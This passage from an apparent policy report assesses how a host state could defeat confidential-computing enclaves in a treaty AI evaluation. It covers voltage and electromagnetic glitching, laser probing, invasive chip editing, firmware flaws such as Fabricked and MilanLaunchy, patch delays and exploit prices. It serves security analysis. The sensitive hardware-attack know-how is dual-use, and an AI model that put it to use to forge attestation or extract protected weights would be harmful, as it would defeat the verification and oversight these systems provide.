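### Faults on newer and better-defended chips

Smaller transistors do not by themselves prevent faults. Ledger, which sells devices for storing cryptocurrency keys, attacked a phone processor made on TSMC's 4-nanometre process, which is about as advanced as the processes used for current AI chips. Its engineers sent a brief, strong current through a coil above the chip to produce an electromagnetic pulse. *Is Your Smartphone’s Hardware Safe?* (2025) reports that they started in February 2025 and by early May could run their own code at the chip's highest privilege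 level. They made about one attempt a second, and between 0.1% and 1% of attempts succeeded.

If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

chance of success = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, the attacker needs 1,000 attempts on average (about 17 minutes), and about 3,000 (50 minutes) for a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. If each attempt has a 1% chance, five minutes are enough to reach 95%. These estimates are rough, since Buhren and colleagues found that their successes were not evenly spread over time.

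Ledger has a commercial interest in showing that phones are insecure, but MediaTek, which designed the chip, did not deny the result. It said such attacks were out of scope for a consumer product, much as Intel and AMD have said about interposers. The article names two authors and a third person who helped. Assuming two engineers worked on it full-time for three months at $200,000 a year each, the labour would have cost $100,000.

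A pulse works on a 4 nm chip because it only has to upset an instruction at the right moment, not pick out one transistor. A laser is more selective, so the attacker has to find the right spot. *Shoot on (Core)Sight* (2026) describes how researchers used a laser to reopen the locked debugging port of the RP2350, a Raspberry Pi microcontroller. Transistors emit a faint glow when they switch, and the team photographed this glow to see which parts of the chip were active. That narrowed the search, but they still had to scan the area with the laser to find where a laser pulse had the desired effect.

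Defenses designed into a chip can make attacks slower and harder. Microsoft built the security processor of its Xbox One console with random delays, disabled debugging ports and hardware that isolates regions of memory. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The “Unhackable” Xbox One*, nobody broke its first-stage program for about 12 years. Markus Gaasedelen then broke it with two voltage glitches in a row. Each glitch worked about 1% of the time, so the pair worked about once in 10,000 attempts, and he needed millions of trial runs to find the settings. Schneier on Security's *Microsoft Xbox One Hacked* (2026) adds that he had to build new instruments because he could not see what the processor was doing.

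The number of trial runs is a better measure of the work than the 12 years, because for most of that time nobody may have been trying very hard. If each run took three seconds, as on AMD's servers, a million runs would take 35 days on one machine and three and a half days on ten. A state can buy ten machines more easily than it can hire a specialist to work out which two instructions to hit.

Researchers have repeatedly broken even chips whose only purpose is to protect keys. In *Triple Exploit Chain with Laser Fault Injection on a Secure Element*, Hériveaux (2022) describes how his team broke one of Microchip's key-storage chips with a single laser fault, reported in 2020, and its successor with a double fault, reported in 2021. Microchip released another revision with new countermeasures, and he found three more vulnerabilities in it. All the revisions used the same silicon and differed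 only in the program in read-only memory, so a redesigned circuit might have resisted the attacks better.

Faults can also expose stored secrets directly. In *Unlimited Results Breaking Firmware Encryption*, Abdellatif (2022) used one well-timed electromagnetic pulse to read the key fuses of an ESP32, a cheap microcontroller.

| Experiment | Target | Disturbance | Success per attempt | Reported time |
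|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buhren and colleagues | AMD server processors, Zen 1 to Zen 3 | voltage | 0.13–0.20% | average wait of 13.5 to 46.5 minutes once tuned |
| Jacob and colleagues | AMD desktop and laptop processors, Zen 2 and Zen 3 | voltage | not given | 2 to 3 hours per new device |
| Ledger | 4 nm phone processor | electromagnetic | 0.1–1% | minutes, after about three months of development |
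| Abdellatif | ESP32 microcontroller | electromagnetic | about 0.6% | not given |
| Semiconductor Engineering on Gaasedelen | Xbox One security processor | two voltage glitches | about 0.01% | millions of tuning runs |

Only the first row concerns processors that run confidential virtual machines. Ledger's phone result makes it plausible that a pulse would also disturb a current server chip, but the phone chip had no special protection against faults.

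### Measuring power and electromagnetic fields

A transistor draws current when it switches, so a chip's power consumption depends slightly on the data it is processing. An attacker can record the current, or the electromagnetic field above the chip, while the chip uses a secret key many times. Averaging the recordings removes most of the activity unrelated to the key. *Systematic Literature Review of EM-SCA Attacks on Encryption* (2024) describes an attack on NewHope512, an encryption scheme designed to resist quantum computers, that recovered the whole message every time from as few as 256 recordings. The attacked code came from a library for microcontrollers.

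A server processor is much noisier, because dozens of cores and their supporting circuits draw current at once. Averaging N recordings reduces random noise by a factor of √N, so if the noise were ten times greater, the attacker would need a hundred times as many recordings, or 25,600 instead of 256. The host state could collect them by starting its own enclaves and having the chip sign attestation reports repeatedly. At one report a second, this would take about seven hours.

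The factor of ten is only an illustration, and the step from a microcontroller to a server chip is an extrapolation. Designers can also use masking, which mixes each secret value with fresh random numbers so that simple averaging no longer reveals it. A well-masked design could require far more recordings. But masking depends on the attacker seeing the secret only through many noisy measurements, so it doesn't give this protection against someone who can stop the chip and read its registers.

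### Reading a chip with light

Silicon is transparent to near-infrared light, so an engineer can focus an infrared laser on a transistor through the back of the chip. The reflection changes slightly with the transistor's voltage, and chipmakers use this to find defects. Many advanced chips sit face down in their packages, with their backs facing outward. *Defense-in-Depth* (2019) notes that such chips do not need polishing before an attacker probes them, and that advanced failure-analysis laboratories have the necessary laser microscopes.

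In 2017, Tajik and colleagues used optical probing against a Kintex-7 FPGA, a chip whose circuitry the customer configures with an encrypted file. *The Unpatchable Silicon* (2021) recounts that they located the wires carrying the decrypted file and read it there, without attacking the encryption itself. A host state could use the same approach to get an enclave's keys, provided it could find the right wires.

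To read a changing signal, the attacker must be able to repeat the computation. A newer method, laser logic state imaging, reads a value that does not change. The attacker varies the supply voltage slightly at a known rate, so that only the transistors that are switched on show up in the reflected light. The resulting image shows which bits are 1 and which are 0. This is difficult on a working chip because its registers change billions of times a second, and a secure chip may erase its secrets if someone stops its clock.

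Mitard, Monfared and colleagues (2025), in *Chypnosis*, stopped the clock indirectly by very quickly lowering the supply voltage to a narrow band in which the logic no longer switches but the registers keep their contents. This also stopped the sensors meant to detect tampering. The researchers could then read the secret bits with the laser, or without optics by sending microwaves into the power supply and measuring the reflections, which vary with the registers' contents. Either method needed only one measurement, so masking did not help.

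The experiment's conditions favoured the attacker. The researchers targeted 28 nm FPGAs on boards they chose for direct access to the chip's power supply. Attackers using the method also study a practice device before the real one, and they have to know roughly how fast the chip's clock runs. A host state could arrange all of this with spare servers, but a server processor has several power supplies and far more circuitry to search.

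It is less certain that light can still separate the relevant circuits on a 5 nm chip. An ordinary microscope can distinguish two points only if they are at least about this far apart:

smallest distance = wavelength ÷ (2 × numerical aperture)

Mitard and colleagues used 1,300 nm light, and their best lens had a numerical aperture of 0.76 (a measure of how wide a cone of light it collects), which gives a resolution of about 855 nm. That is much larger than a transistor on a 28 nm chip, but the method still worked because the attacker only has to tell the pattern of a stored 1 from that of a stored 0. On a 5 nm chip, many more memory cells fit under the same spot, and their signals overlap.

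Better optics can recover some of the loss. Special lenses that touch the silicon raise the aperture, and visible light has a shorter wavelength than infrared. Chipmakers have reason to pursue both because they must debug their own products. *Automatic Extraction of Secrets from the Transistor Jungle using Laser-Assisted Side-Channel Attacks* (2021) cites engineers who in 2015 presented optical techniques for the 10 nm generation and probed with visible light through 10 micrometres of silicon. Visible light barely penetrates silicon, so the laboratory has to grind the chip down to about that thickness and keep it running. A state could therefore plausibly read a modern chip optically, but this extrapolates from 28 nm FPGAs to current server processors.

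### Imaging and rewiring the circuit

An invasive attack opens the chip's package to image, probe or alter the circuit. To recover a complete design, a laboratory removes the package with acid or by milling and usually cuts one sample in half to measure how thick the layers are. It then strips another sample layer by layer and photographs each layer with an electron microscope, which takes thousands of images for a large chip. Software joins the images, stacks the layers, identifies the transistors and wires, and produces a netlist, a list of the circuit's components and how they connect.

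This destroys the samples, and it generally recovers the chip's design rather than the target chip's secrets. It helps the host state prepare, because every processor of a given model has the same layout, and a map from a practice chip shows where the target's keys and tamper sensors are. The burned-in key differs from chip to chip, so the host state still has to extract it from the target.

Karadağ, Klix and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 187 peer-reviewed papers on hardware reverse engineering. They describe a widening gap between academic research and modern chips, and say the field is concentrated in national security and supply-chain work partly because it needs skilled staff and multi-million-dollar equipment. They tried to reproduce the results of the 30 papers with published tools or data, and succeeded for seven. A host state therefore could not download a working method,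 although it can for the newest interposer.

The review is better evidence about universities than about governments, because it left out technical reports and non-English work, and a state laboratory would have little reason to publish. IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence services, has run a programme called RAVEN to image whole advanced chips, so at least one government wanted the capability enough to pay for it.

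A focused ion beam can alter a chip by cutting wires a few at a time and depositing metal to make new connections. An attacker could in principle use it to disable a sensor or bring a hidden signal to the surface. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, argues that AI chips made on processes below 7 nm have features too small for the most common tools, which use gallium ions. He cites a source for this but did not test it. A state could also buy a less common tool, which may work at a finer scale.

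Petrie's broader argument also depends on his design. He proposes thousands of security circuits on each chip, so an attacker would have to make thousands of precise edits without damaging anything. An enclave has far fewer points that an attacker must edit. If one connection controls whether the debugging port is open, a single precise edit could be enough.

No published experiment gives a price for invasive work on a current server processor, but a rough estimate is possible. If a laboratory has $10 million of equipment that lasts five years and employs ten specialists who cost $200,000 a year each, it costs $4 million a year, split equally between equipment and staff. A project that occupied the whole laboratory would cost $2 million if it took six months and $12 million if it took three years. A state that already runs such a laboratory would mainly have to postpone other work.

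### Tamper sensors

Vendors can add circuits that detect an attack and respond. Smartcards commonly monitor their supply voltage. Jacob and colleagues report that Intel has built fault detectors into its management engine, the counterpart of AMD's security processor, but they attacked only AMD's chips. Buhren and colleagues cite an NVIDIA patent for a circuit in which parts of a chip with separate power supplies monitor each other's voltage, though NVIDIA's current GPUs may not contain it.

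Buhren and colleagues thought glitch detectors were promising but warned that some glitches might cause faults without triggering a given detector. Mitard and colleagues showed something similar by defeating sensors on their frozen FPGAs, although these were mostly academic designs, and the makers of secure chips keep theirs secret. A host state can test its method on spare processors until it no longer triggers the sensors, without knowing how they work.

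The chip's response to an alarm matters at least as much as the sensor's sensitivity. If the chip merely resets, the attacker can try again after a few seconds. If it destroyed its attestation key at the first alarm, the attacker would need a new processor after every detected failure. At Buhren and colleagues' success rate on Zen 3, an attacker would use up about 775 chips on average before one attempt worked, assuming the sensor caught every failure. That is $7.75 million at an assumed $10,000 per processor, and the attack would almost certainly fail if it had to work on a single registered chip.

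Commercial vendors have good reason not to do this, because an ordinary power fault in a data centre could trip the same sensor and ruin a customer's hardware. For one treaty evaluation, the two states might accept that risk and keep a few spare servers. But somebody would have to build the chip, and the host state could still look for a disturbance that the sensor misses.

Another defense would leave the fault possible but make the stolen key useless. Buhren and colleagues propose that the chip derive its keys from a hash of the loaded firmware rather than from a version number that the firmware supplies. An attacker's code would then receive only the key derived from its own hash, and the relying state would not accept signatures made with that key. The drawback is that every harmless update would also change the key.

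### The only chip with the key

The evaluation rules affect invasive attacks more than glitching. Suppose an invasive method succeeds on 20% of chips and ruins the rest. If the relying state accepts a report from any genuine processor, the host state can buy ten and have an 89% chance of extracting at least one key, and the failures cost it only money. If the relying state accepts only one registered chip, the chance is 20%, and a failure leaves the host state with no working server to present at the evaluation.

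A host state in that position would practise for longer and avoid methods it could not make reliable. It might also prefer a glitch with a low success rate to an invasive attack with a high one, because a failed glitch usually leaves the chip intact. So registration helps most when the chip also resists fault injection. On a chip like those Buhren and colleagues attacked, the host state would keep trying until it succeeded.

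An attack that extracts the attestation key may be useful to the host state even if it destroys the chip, because the state can then forge reports without the chip. The destruction would be a concern only if inspectors came to examine the chip.

Reading the model during the run is harder, because the chip has to keep working while the laboratory probes it. This is especially difficult with a data-centre GPU, whose memory is inside the package. Petrie suggests hiding security circuits in the logic layer of the GPU's stacked memory because that layer is hard to reach. Karadağ and colleagues note that laboratories can mill off the metal lid that covers several chips in one package, but the cooler presses on that lid, and a GPU running a large model without its cooler would soon overheat. The host state could slow the GPU down and cool it some other way, but it would then have to explain the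 delay to any relying state waiting for the result.

A state could read few of a model's weights by probing one spot on a chip. The weights of a frontier model fill the memory of several GPUs, but a laser or a probe reads a few bits at a time. If a probe could read a million bits a second, reading a model with 1 trillion 8-bit weights would take about 93 days, while reading a 256-bit cryptographic key would take a fraction of a second. A state would therefore use a laboratory attack to extract a key, as in the bus attacks, and the only slow step would be finding the right place on the chip.

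*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists tamper resistance against attackers up to the level of states as an open problem. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) argues for a more modest standard, in which tampering leaves traces that inspectors can find, as with the seals that nuclear inspectors use. This could deter a host state that feared exposure, and it suits invasive attacks, which leave a milled lid or thinned silicon. But a voltage glitch may leave only two solder marks on the motherboard, or none if the attacker uses spring-loaded probes. And if the inspectors open the server after the evaluation, the host state may already have the weights.

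## The record of undisclosed flaws and slow patches

Tapping the memory bus or glitching a chip takes equipment, which may leave traces. If the host state knows of a flaw in the enclave's firmware or microcode, it only has to run a program on a server it already controls, and this leaves no physical traces for an inspector to find inside the case.

Vendors can repair most flaws of this kind, unlike the weaknesses of the memory bus. The host state therefore needs a flaw that the vendor has not fixed yet, or one that the relying state does not know to ask about. Intelligence services do not publish the flaws they know about, so the best evidence is the record of flaws that outside researchers have reported. The dates in that record show how long somebody could have used each flaw before a relying state could protect itself.

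### Fabricked

In *FABRICKED* (2026), Schlüter, Wech and Shinde broke AMD's SEV-SNP with software alone. An AMD server processor consists of several pieces of silicon joined by an internal network. The network uses the address in each request to route it to memory or to a device such as a network card. At startup, AMD's security processor sets the routing rules for memory, and the motherboard's firmware sets the rules for devices. AMD's design does not trust this firmware because the machine's operator can replace it. The firmware is supposed to lock the device rules when it finishes, but the security processor never checked that it had.

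An unlocked rule would have been harmless by itself, because SEV-SNP keeps nothing important at device addresses. But the researchers found that when the security processor wrote to memory, the network checked the device rules first, so if a device rule covered part of memory, the security processor's writes to that part were misrouted.

The researchers used this while SEV-SNP was starting up, when the security processor fills in a table that records who may use each page of memory. Its writes never reached the table, but the processor continued as if they had. As a result, the table no longer kept the operator out of protected pages.

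They could then switch on the debugging setting of a virtual machine that had already passed attestation, and have the security processor decrypt its memory. As in DDRop, they could only scramble the setting, so each try had a 50% chance of working. Over 1,006 runs, the attack took 1.59 milliseconds on average, including failed tries, and the victim could not detect the failures. They could also start altered software and make its attestation report show the fingerprint of the agreed software, which worked every time.

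The attack needs no interposer, so it costs almost nothing per machine. The two programs that corrupt the table and switch on debugging total about 450 lines of code. Most of the work was reverse engineering the closed firmware to learn what that code had to do.

AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) rates the flaw 5.9 out of 10 (medium). It scores the flaw as a loss of integrity but not of confidentiality, although the researchers read protected memory. A relying state that reacted only to flaws rated "high" would have ignored this one.

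### Eight months between report and publication

The researchers told AMD about Fabricked on 3 August 2025. AMD released the first fix, for its newest server line, on 26 November, and fixes for the older affected lines by 15 December. AMD publicly disclosed the flaw on 14 April 2026, 254 days after learning of it.

There was no fix for the first 115 days, and for the next 139 days there was one but the public did not know why it mattered. During this second period, a host state may know more about the flaw than the relying state. Schlüter and colleagues point out that cloud providers, who may be the attackers, have to hear of a flaw before their customers do because they install the patches. A host state with a cooperative motherboard maker could compare the old firmware with the new, see which check AMD had added and infer the flaw, while the relying state would not have known to refuse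 the old version.

Four other flaws had similar timetables. Foreshadow and Downfall leaked enclave data through the processor's internal caches and buffers. CacheWarp undid a virtual machine's recent writes to memory. The microcode-signature flaw let an administrator load malicious microcode, the low-level code that controls how the processor carries out instructions. The report dates for all four come from their discoverers' public accounts.

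| Flaw | Enclave | Vendor told | First fix | Public | Old versions fail attestation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreshadow | Intel SGX | January 2018 | by August 2018 | August 2018 | unclear |
| Downfall | Intel SGX | August 2022 | August 2023 | August 2023 | unclear |
| CacheWarp | AMD SEV-SNP | April 2023 | by November 2023 | November 2023 | once the verifier raises its minimum |
| Microcode signatures | AMD SEV-SNP | September 2024 | 13 December 2024 | 3 February 2025 | once the verifier raises its minimum |
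| Flaws from Google's TDX review | Intel TDX | April to September 2025 | by February 2026 | 10 February 2026 | same day with early data, 10 February 2027 by default |
| Device-write flaw | AMD SEV-SNP | unclear | 4 September 2025 | 14 April 2026 | once the verifier raises its minimum |
| Fabricked | AMD SEV-SNP | 3 August 2025 | 26 November 2025 | 14 April 2026 | once the verifier raises its minimum |
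| MilanLaunchy | AMD SEV-SNP (Milan) | 6 January 2026 | 2021 | 12 May 2026 | a forged report can still pass |

Where both dates are known, flaws were published four to twelve months after they were reported. The fix for the device-write flaw, which let a host corrupt an enclave's memory, circulated before publication for even longer than the fix for Fabricked. *AMD Security Vulnerabilities* (2026), by the server maker Thomas-Krenn, dates AMD's fix for one processor generation to 4 September 2025, 222 days before the flaw was published.

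The first announcement of a flaw may not list every affected processor. AMD announced the microcode-signature flaw on 3 February 2025 but didn't add its newest processors, the Zen 5 generation, to the affected list until 7 April, with a server fix due that month. During those nine weeks, a relying state that chose a Zen 5 server because it was not on the list would have chosen a vulnerable machine.

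The table also gives a rough measure of how often an outsider had an unpublished break. Together, CacheWarp, the microcode-signature flaw and Fabricked were known to outsiders but unpublished for about 19 months, or 43% of the 45 months from January 2023 to September 2026. The figure does not apply to every AMD processor, since CacheWarp did not affect the newer ones. It also leaves out flaws missing from the table and the time researchers had a working attack before reporting it.

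Attackers can also use flaws long before anyone reports them. AMD's list of products affected by Fabricked goes back to the server line it launched in March 2021. If the missing check dates from that line's first firmware, SEV-SNP had this hole for more than four and a half years before the first fix. The microcode-signature flaw went back to AMD's first EPYC servers, from 2017. A skilled attacker could have found a usable flaw in SEV-SNP on almost any day from 2021 to late 2025, but outsiders can't tell whether a state did.

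### How often new flaws appear

Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* list eight notices about confidential virtual machines between February 2024 and August 2026, about one every four months. They vary in importance. One concerns faulty random numbers on AMD's Zen 5 processors and affects only software that uses certain versions of an instruction. The latest, from 11 August 2026, covers flaws in Intel TDX that could let a malicious host bypass attestation checks or decrypt protected memory.

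Google tells most customers that they do not need to act, because it has already updated its servers. In the running example, the host state updates the servers, so the relying state cannot trust a similar promise.

Intel's *Platform Security Guidance* lists five rounds of repairs to SGX and TDX between February 2024 and February 2026, covering 24 groups of flaws. Eleven of those groups, spread over three of the rounds, affected the fifth-generation Xeon, a processor that a treaty might well have chosen. In August 2026, Intel (2026) gave a high severity rating to a new set of flaws in the TDX module, the Intel software that manages TDX virtual machines.

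Vulnerability counts cannot show which vendor is safer. Intel (2026) claims that AMD reported 77% more vulnerabilities in its confidential-computing firmware than Intel did from 2023 to 2025. But Intel is a competitor, and researchers find more flaws in systems that are easier to inspect. Schlüter and colleagues considered Intel's equivalent of the check that failed in Fabricked, but gave up because it was closed and undocumented. They turned to AMD because it had published documentation and some source code. Intel's secrecy might not deter a state with more time or stolen documents.

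*Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues, 2026) describes a review of TDX that Google did with Intel in the second and third quarters of 2025. The reviewers found one vulnerability that gave the host complete control over an enclave and four that leaked the TDX module's confidential memory, all in the latest production release. If the paper's five named authors had each worked on the review full-time for six months at $200,000 a year, the labour would have cost $500,000.

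A state might need more effort than Google's team, which had Intel's guidance and documentation. But the team did not examine side channels and had no source code for MCHECK, a closed program that checks the machine's configuration before TDX starts. Intel fixed several flaws in that program during 2025. Google and Microsoft had each reviewed the TDX module with Intel before, and both reviews found vulnerabilities, so if the next review found none, that would be weak evidence that none remain.

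### How a TCB recovery works

A patch protects the relying state only if attestation shows that the host has installed it. After researchers used the Spectre flaws to read SGX enclaves in 2018, Intel issued a microcode fix, but The Register's *Spectre haunts Intel's SGX defense* (2018) warned that a malicious administrator could revert it. A TCB recovery, which has five steps, should reveal such a reversal.

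1. The vendor writes the fix and raises the security version number of the part it has repaired.
2. The vendor sends the fix to motherboard and server makers, who build it into their own firmware packages and test them.
3. The operator installs the package and usually restarts the machine.
4. The chip derives an attestation key for the new version, and the vendor issues a matching certificate.
5. The vendor publishes data on which versions are current. The relying state's software compares the report with this data and labels the machine up to date or out of date.

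The third step can take minutes or require downtime, depending on the flaw. Of the eleven groups that affected the fifth-generation Xeon, seven needed a new TDX module, which a suitably equipped server can load while running. One needed microcode that the operating system can load. The other three needed new motherboard firmware, so the operator had to wait for the manufacturer to release it and then restart the machine.

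Even careful operators do not patch all their machines at once. Flashbots' *TDX Security Update 2026.08.11* (2026) announced that the company had fixed the affected systems before Intel disclosed the flaws. Machines in its BuilderNet network had not yet received the fix, although Flashbots did not think the flaws put that network at risk.

The fifth step has a long grace period by default. Intel publishes new verification data on the day it discloses a flaw, but a verifier receives it only by requesting the "early" version. Otherwise, the verifier gets the "standard" version, which Intel updates twelve months later. The TDX flaws that Google found became public on 10 February 2026, and the standard data will not reflect them until 10 February 2027. A relying state that used the default in October 2026 would therefore treat a TDX module with a published flaw as up to date.

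Commercial customers have a reason to want this delay. If old versions failed on the day of disclosure, services would stop working at any company whose supplier was slow to deliver new firmware. A relying state that needs one evaluation can postpone it, so it should use the early data. AMD has no equivalent default. Its bulletins list the version numbers that contain a fix, and each verifier sets its own minimum version.

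van Schaik, Seto and colleagues tested how well updates protect real products in a study known as SGX.Fail. They examined the Secret blockchain network and PowerDVD, a program that plays copy-protected films. Both relied on SGX, and SGX.Fail's *How Stuff Gets eXposed* concludes that neither vendor could meet its security goals. In autumn 2022 the researchers obtained Secret's master key through a processor flaw that Intel had disclosed that August. The network was still accepting vulnerable machines, partly because refusing them would have shut out its own members. The team advised developers to plan for the next TCB recovery and assume that SGX would break again.

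The software that checks the report can also have flaws. For about a year, Intel's verification library could omit some TDX flaws from the list of known problems it returned. The overall label stayed correct, so a relying state that refused every out-of-date machine was safe from this error. A state that used the list to accept out-of-date machines with only harmless flaws might have accepted one with a dangerous flaw.

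### Flaws that no update repairs

An update works when the faulty code can be replaced and the attestation key for the new version is still secret. Both conditions have failed on AMD's Milan servers, which use Zen 3 and were the first with SEV-SNP.

In 2021 AMD disclosed a flaw in how Milan's security processor decrypts its firmware. The bulletin gave almost no technical detail, and nobody had publicly shown that an attacker could exploit the flaw. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes how two researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences searched old AMD bulletins for leads, reverse engineered this flaw and built an attack they call MilanLaunchy. The attack runs the attacker's code on the security processor and then starts the server normally.

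The faulty program is in read-only memory, and Milan processors do not stop an operator from going back to old firmware. AMD therefore raised the version number in 2021, so that an attacker who broke the old firmware would get only that version's key.

The researchers' second attack, BadFuse, defeated that defense. Milan's secret is burned into fuses, tiny links that the manufacturer sets permanently. AMD had blocked the firmware from reading them but not from changing them. Code running on the old firmware could exploit this to recover the secret, which gives an attacker the key for every version, as the voltage glitch did.

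The researchers reported BadFuse to AMD on 8 April 2026. Three weeks later AMD replied that its internal expert saw no need for action, because the attack depends on MilanLaunchy, which uses an already disclosed flaw. A state that relies on attestation still can't use it to tell a patched Milan server from a compromised one, so it should refuse all Milan servers. The researchers tested only Milan, and AMD's Zen 4 and Zen 5 processors have an additional check that stops MilanLaunchy.

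This case also makes the published flaw lists look less reassuring, because a state that read the 2021 bulletin had a lead on a working attack more than four years before the public saw one. The other bulletins contain many leads that nobody has followed up in public.

Interposer attacks such as TEE.fail and DDRop also fall outside TCB recovery, since no update can change the memory encryption they exploit.

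Vendors leave customers to defend against some side channels, which reveal data indirectly, for instance through timing or the pattern of memory accesses. In April 2026 researchers from the University of California San Diego, the German institute CISPA and Google showed that a malicious host could use a side channel to infer data from TDX virtual machines. Intel responded in *TDXRay* (2026) that developers can prevent this by writing software whose memory accesses do not depend on secrets. AMD's *Prefetcher Side Channel Attack* describes a similar weakness, which also depends on how the victim's program handles its secrets. Under a treaty, whoever writes the evaluation software would have to prevent some of these leaks, and both states would have to check the code for them as well as for deliberate deception by its developers.

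### Demanding the newest version

Accepting only the newest version protects a relying state from every published flaw that has a fix, apart from cases like Milan. It also removes some secret flaws, because vendors rewrite code for other reasons or find the same flaws themselves. A host state that had rehearsed its attack on an older version would have to test it again, possibly with only days left.

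Requiring the newest firmware does not protect against a flaw that no version fixes yet. For example, from August to late November 2025, the newest AMD firmware was vulnerable to the Fabricked attack.

New versions also add code. Version 1.5 of the TDX module added 34,862 lines to version 1.0, mainly so that cloud companies could move a running virtual machine between servers and run one virtual machine inside another. Google's review concentrated on these additions. An evaluation on one server needs neither feature, but the code ships in the same module. Treaty parties could ask Intel for a smaller module without them, though Intel would have to maintain a special product for very few customers.

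The two states also need time to agree on software. Each update changes the fingerprints, so they have to check the new components and repeat their tests. An update may give the host state a legitimate reason to restart the server or replace its firmware shortly before the evaluation, when the relying state would prefer nobody touched it.

One compromise is to agree early on the processor model and a rule for choosing the version, then fix the version a few days before the run. Inspectors could watch the installation, and the relying state could postpone the run if the vendor announced a new flaw. This leaves less time to prepare an attack on a particular version, but it does little against a flaw like the microcode-signature one, which persisted across several processor generations.

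### How long a secret flaw lasts and what it sells for

A state that finds a flaw and keeps it secret can use it until someone else finds and reports it. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, RAND, 2017), the best-known study of how long that takes, examined more than 200 zero-day exploits, dated from 2002 to 2016, that a private research group had collected. The flaws lasted 6.9 years on average after the group found them. A quarter lasted less than a year and a half, and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. Outsiders publicly disclosed about 5.7% of a given stock of flaws within a year. The median time to turn a flaw into a working exploit was 22 days.

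These figures are old, and they describe ordinary software such as operating systems and browsers, not enclave firmware. They come from one group's collection, which may not be typical. Ablon and Bogart also could not count flaws that another government had found and kept secret, so the true rate of rediscovery was probably higher.

The average number of usable flaws a state holds depends on how often it finds them and how long they last:

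average number held = flaws found per year × years each stays usable

If a team found one usable enclave flaw every three years and each lasted 6.9 years, RAND's average, the state would hold 2.3 flaws at a time on average. If each lasted one year, the average would be 0.33, and the state would have nothing to use most of the time. Enclave firmware changes often, which suggests a lifetime below RAND's average, though Fabricked and the microcode-signature flaw suggest that some flaws last for years. The rate of discovery is even harder to estimate, but Google's team found five flaws in two quarters, so one every three years is a modest target for a well-funded group.

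A state could also buy a flaw. Public price lists mostly cover phones and browsers, where demand is greatest. In 2024 the broker Crowdfense offered $5 million to $7 million for a chain of flaws that breaks into an iPhone. The closest public figure for servers is the $250,000 reward that Google announced the same year for a complete escape from a virtual machine in KVM, the software that runs virtual machines on its cloud. Google offers that reward so that it can fix the flaw, and a buyer who wanted to keep the flaw secret would probably have to pay more. An enclave flaw could well cost less than an iPhone exploit, because an attacker needs control of the server to use it and so there are fewer potential buyers.

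At the assumed salaries, finding a flaw the way Google's team did would cost a few hundred thousand dollars, and buying one might cost up to a few million. Both are small sums for a state. Buying would mainly save time, if a seller had a flaw for the right processor and version.

### AI systems that search for flaws

Google's TDX review is also the clearest evidence of how AI came to be used in this work. The team used Gemini, Google's language model, to analyse the code, and NotebookLM, a research assistant built on Gemini, to navigate Intel's specifications. It chose these tools because language models had improved significantly since its previous review in 2023. Conventional source-code analysis tools produced few results.

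Gemini's contribution is less clear, because the summary of the review does not credit it with any of the five vulnerabilities. AMD credits Fabricked to three researchers at ETH Zurich and the microcode-signature flaw to five people at Google. So there is good evidence that AI has helped experts examine an enclave, but no AI system demonstrably broke one by itself in these cases.

An AI model would help an attacker most by taking on labour-intensive work. The Fabricked and MilanLaunchy teams spent much of their effort reverse engineering undocumented firmware. A model that did this well could search every old security bulletin for leads, or compare a new firmware release with the previous one within hours of its arrival at a motherboard maker. A state would not have to tell the vendor about any flaws it found.

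Vendors have the source code and design documents, so they could gain even more from the same tools. If they search their firmware before release, they will keep some flaws from reaching customers and remove some that states already hold. They still have to get each fix to the server. In the 2025 and 2026 cases, the delays came largely from embargoes and firmware distribution, which a faster search does not shorten.

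AI could also make rediscovery more common, because many groups would be running similar models on the same code. At RAND's old rate of 5.7% a year, the chance that someone else would find and disclose a given flaw during Fabricked's 254-day embargo is about 4%. At ten times that rate, it would be about 33%. More frequent rediscovery would shorten the life of secret flaws and make a state's stock of them less dependable. But some of the finders would be other attackers, and a longer embargo would give them more time to use the flaws.

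The relying state could search the agreed software for flaws itself before the evaluation. This would work best on parts with published source code, such as the TDX module and some of AMD's firmware. For closed parts such as MCHECK, it would need either the vendor's cooperation or the same reverse engineering as the host state. Because the host state needs only one flaw, the relying state would have to find them all and persuade the vendor to fix them before the run.

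## Past cases of well-funded attackers with the device in hand

Governments rarely reveal how they broke into a protected device, but a few cases have become public, as have attacks by private specialists, with some record of the money, time and result. These cases involve phones, security chips, television cards and game consoles rather than servers, so they are only a rough guide to the cost of breaking an enclave.

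### The San Bernardino iPhone

On 3 December 2015, the day after a terrorist attack in San Bernardino, California, the FBI seized the iPhone 5c of one of the attackers. The phone imposed growing delays between passcode guesses and could erase its data after ten wrong ones. The FBI asked the National Security Agency (NSA) for help, but the NSA could not get into the phone either, as Skorobogatov recounts in *The bumpy road towards iPhone 5c NAND mirroring* (2016). In February 2016 the US Department of Justice obtained a court order requiring Apple to help, which Apple contested. On 28 March, 116 days after the seizure, the department told the court that the FBI had got into the phone without Apple's help.

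The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Special Inquiry Regarding the Accuracy of FBI Statements Concerning its Capabilities* (2018) attributes part of the delay to poor communication within the FBI. The unit in charge of the phone had not made sure that a second unit, which worked with outside vendors on national security tools, was also looking for a method. The second unit's chief began contacting vendors around 11 February, ten weeks after the seizure. He knew that one vendor had worked on a method for many months and was almost 90% finished, and he asked it to prioritize that work. A vendor, apparently the same one, came forward on 16 March. If the last tenth of the work took those 34 days and the rest went at the same pace, developing the method took about eleven months.

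The FBI treats the price of its iPhone hacking tool as classified. Senator Dianne Feinstein put it at $900,000, while a remark by James Comey, then the FBI's director, implied at least $1.3 million (Tucker, 2017, *Sen. Feinstein cites fee she says FBI paid for hacking tool*). According to 9to5Mac, the government had admitted only that the price was less than a million dollars, which favours Feinstein's figure. Comey also said the FBI could use the tool on other iPhones of the same generation running the same version of Apple's software, according to the privacy association IAPP.

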